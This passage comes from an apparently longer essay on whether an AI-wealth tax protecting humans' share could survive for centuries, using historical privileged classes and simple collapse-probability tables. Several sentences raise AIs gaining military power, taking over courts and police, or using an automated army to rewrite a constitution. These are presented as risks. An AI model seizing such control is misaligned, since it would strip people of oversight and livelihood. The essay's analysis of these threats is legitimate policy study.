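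Military rivalry would matter at least as much with AI as it did in these cases. Japan's new leaders feared the Western powers and wanted a conscript army and a treasury that could pay for it. The banner people lost their patron when the Qing dynasty fell. States that tax AI heavily may likewise fall behind states that don't, and AIs could themselves become the stronger military power.

New wealth that their privileges did not cover hurt the landowners and the guilds most, much as ride-hailing apps hurt the owners of taxi medallions. People who relied on rules protecting particular jobs or kinds of property would be vulnerable in the same way. A tax on all AI-held wealth is more durable because it can cover industries that did not exist when legislators wrote it. It is weakest against wealth that officials cannot reach, such as a factory in a tax haven or in orbit, which could undermine the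 tax as Manchester undermined the guild towns.

The political causes apply least well to AI. In all four cases the privileged were a small part of the population, and the people who paid for them were other humans, many of whom wanted the arrangement to end. Abei Iwane made their argument in the 1870s, when he complained that local officials were stopping him from giving up his stipend. He wrote that a man who lives on unearned income for a day deprives somebody else of a day's labour. This argument is much weaker if machines do the work and have no interests of their own. It would apply again if AIs had interests that mattered morally, and some humans might then make it on their behalf.

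The historical cases are least useful as a guide to what happens after a group loses its privileges. Abei was later elected to Japan's parliament and became vice-president of its lower house. Guild masters could keep practising their crafts, and even the poorest Manchus could sell their labour, though for very little. People who lost an income from AI might have nothing to sell, and the AI systems that had taken it away might not need the food, land and clean air that people do.

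These cases cannot give a reliable failure rate because there are only six and they are hand-picked. Historians have written a lot about these groups partly because their privileges lasted so long. A class that lost its privileges within ten years would be much harder to find in the records. Other privileged groups, such as some royal families and churches, have lasted longer than any of the six.

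The French abolished their guilds in 1791, and Beijing stopped the banner stipends in 1924. All four groups lost most of their privileges between those dates or shortly after, while industry was spreading and states were competing fiercely. Privileges that had survived centuries of slow growth did not last long once growth sped up. An economy run by AI might change much faster still.

### What a small yearly risk does over centuries

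If an arrangement has the same chance *r* of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving for *t* years is

(1 − *r*)^*t*.

The samurai and the bannermen each kept their stipends for about 270 years. One collapse in 270 years implies a yearly risk of about 0.4%, which the table includes only as a rough illustration.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
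|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.4% | 67% | 1.8% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An arrangement with a constant 1% yearly risk of collapse is more likely than not to end within 69 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 9,500. Any constant risk above zero means that it will eventually collapse.

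An arrangement could last forever only if its yearly risk of ending kept falling fast enough. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and halves every 50 years. The yearly risks never add up to more than about 0.73, and the arrangement has about a 48% chance of lasting forever. If the risk falls more slowly, to half of 1% after 100 years, a third of 1% after 200 and a quarter of 1% after 300, the chance of survival is 9% after a thousand years and keeps falling towards zero.

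If collapse comes mainly from economic change, the risk may also depend on how many times the economy doubles rather than how many years pass. Suppose each doubling brings a 5% chance of collapse. An economy growing 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, so the arrangement has an 86% chance of surviving a century. At 15% growth the chance is about 36%, and if the economy doubles every year it is 0.6%. The 5% is invented, but the calculation suggests why a record of 270 years in an almost stagnant economy offers little reassurance about a fast-growing one.

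### Lapses that people can repair

Many collapses are not final, although the calculation so far counts them as if they were. In 1776 the French minister Turgot abolished the guilds of Paris. He fell from office a few months later, the crown restored the guilds, and they lasted another 15 years. Some of the English guilds that Henry VIII dissolved in the 1530s and 1540s also came back, often by paying off the authorities. Britain's pensioners recovered their link to earnings after three decades. The Manchus never recovered their stipends. In 1926 supporters of the old dynasty petitioned the generals who then controlled Beijing to restore the agreement of 1912, and the government refused. The guilds could offer money and the pensioners could vote, but the Manchus had little that anybody in power wanted.

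An arrangement that sometimes lapses can still serve people well for a very long time if they can repair the lapses. Suppose a tax on AI has a 1% chance of lapsing each year, and a lapsed tax has a 10% chance of returning each year. Over the long run, the tax will be in force about 91% of the time. Now suppose that one lapse in ten is irreversible, perhaps because AIs have taken control of the courts and the police. The tax then has only about a 40% chance of going a thousand years without an irreversible lapse, so the rare irreversible lapses matter far more in the long run than the common repairable ones.

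A shrinking share of wealth is repairable in this sense, though slowly. In the earlier example, where a 5% tax holds the human share at 50%, the share would fall to 27% if the tax lapsed for ten years. Restoring the tax would bring the share back to 45% in about 25 years if people again invested the proceeds. Even after fifty years without the tax, which would leave people with only 0.7% of all wealth, getting back to 45% would take about 34 years. This assumes that people could still impose the tax, and owners who had grown that rich would find it much easier to stop them. The power to tax therefore matters more than the share on any given date.

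Some other losses are much harder to undo. A family that sells its land to an AI company may never be able to buy it back. If AIs used an automated army to help them rewrite a constitution, the change would probably be permanent.

### Whether AI could make the arrangement last

AI might lower the yearly risk well below anything in the historical record. Human institutions decay partly because the people who run them die, and their successors want something else or forget why a rule exists. The 1914 promise to the Manchus depended on whichever general held Beijing, and one of them ended it. An AI system could keep the same instructions for centuries. Developers could store many identical copies and compare them regularly to detect a change in any of them. Such a system could run the tax office and publish every payment. If it also controlled the army's weapons, it could refuse an illegal order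 to disperse the legislature.

That kind of stability depends on AI systems that people can trust. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that trustworthiness, and the most dangerous period might come before such systems exist. AI-run institutions would also face rivals with no interest in preserving them. And a rule that never changes can fail by becoming obsolete, as a fixed tax rate would if the growth gap widened. The rules therefore need updating, which gives whoever updates them the power to weaken them.

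AI would make bad arrangements stable too. A government that ended payments to people and then handed policing to loyal AIs might never face the revolt or election that would have restored the payments. Suppose AI cut the yearly chance that the tax lapses from 1% to 0.1%, and the yearly chance that a lapsed tax is restored from 10% to 0.1%. Over the long run, the tax would be in force only half the time, compared with 91% before.

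Ideally, the payments would be hard to cut and easy to restore. A constitution could require two-thirds of voters to approve a cut but only a simple majority to reverse it, with AI systems enforcing both rules. If that kept the chance of a lapse at 0.1% a year and the chance of repair at 10%, the payments would be in force 99% of the time. The AI systems would still have to decide what counted as a cut. Alaska's dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, so a rule based only on the dollar amount would not have counted the value lost to inflation as a cut.
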